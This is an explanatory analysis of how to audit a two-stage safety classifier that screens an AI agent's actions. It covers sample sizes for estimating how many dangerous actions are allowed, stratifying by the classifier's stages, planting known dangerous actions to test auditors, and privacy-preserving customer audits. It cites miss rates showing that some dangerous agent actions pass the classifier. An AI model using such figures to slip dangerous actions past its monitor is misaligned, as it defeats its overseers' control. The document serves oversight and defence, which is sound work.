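A random sample of the actions that ran, including those the classifier never saw, would provide the missing number. The table shows how many allowed actions people would have to check if 17 in every 100,000 were dangerous, and how long that would take at two minutes each.

| Aim | Actions to check | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, if none is dangerous | 3,000 | 100 |
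| Estimate the rate to within about half its value | 90,000 | 3,000 |
| Estimate the rate to within about a fifth of its value | 590,000 | 20,000 |

Most companies can achieve the first aim, but if 17 in every 100,000 actions are dangerous, a sample of 3,000 has only about a 60% chance of containing none. If it contains one, the auditors need to sample 4,740 actions in total, and they should plan for this in advance.

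The classifier's own records can reduce the work, because it judges actions in two stages. The first stage makes a quick decision and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons more carefully about whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic reports that the first stage alone misses 6.6% of dangerous actions and flags 8.5% of safe ones. If 100 of every 100,000 actions are dangerous, the published rates imply this split:

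| Classifier's decision | Actions | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| First stage allowed | 91,400 | 6.6 |
| First stage flagged, second stage allowed | 8,100 | 10.4 |
| Both stages flagged, so blocked | 480 | 83 |

About 8% of the allowed actions would contain about 60% of the dangerous ones. Neyman allocation would give that group 27% of the labels, and the audit would need about a third fewer labels than a simple random sample. But these proportions come from about nine missed cases, so the auditors should still check many of the actions that the first stage allowed. Actions that skip the classifier need their own stratum.

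Auditors can measure how reliable they are by planting known dangerous actions in the sample. If they catch 90% of the planted actions, finding nothing in 3,000 real actions puts the rate of dangerous actions below about 1 in 900. If they catch only 13.6%, as the testers did, the rate could be as high as about 1 in 140. If auditors wrongly marked even 1% of safe actions as dangerous, false alarms would far outnumber real finds, so a second expert should check every action marked dangerous against a written definition of "dangerous".

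Privacy is the harder constraint, because a random audit requires people to read sessions that nobody has flagged, and these can contain private code, passwords and customer data. Anthropic could audit only its employees' sessions, or those of users who have agreed to it, but the results might not apply to anyone else. A model could also grade a much larger random sample while people check a random part of its work, so that people read less private material, though still some.

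Customers could also audit their own sessions and share only the counts, so no outsider would read their code. If 17 in every 100,000 allowed actions were dangerous, and 100 companies with similar amounts of traffic each checked 300 at random, the combined sample of 30,000 would contain about five dangerous actions. Finding five would put the rate for those companies between roughly 5 and 39 per 100,000.
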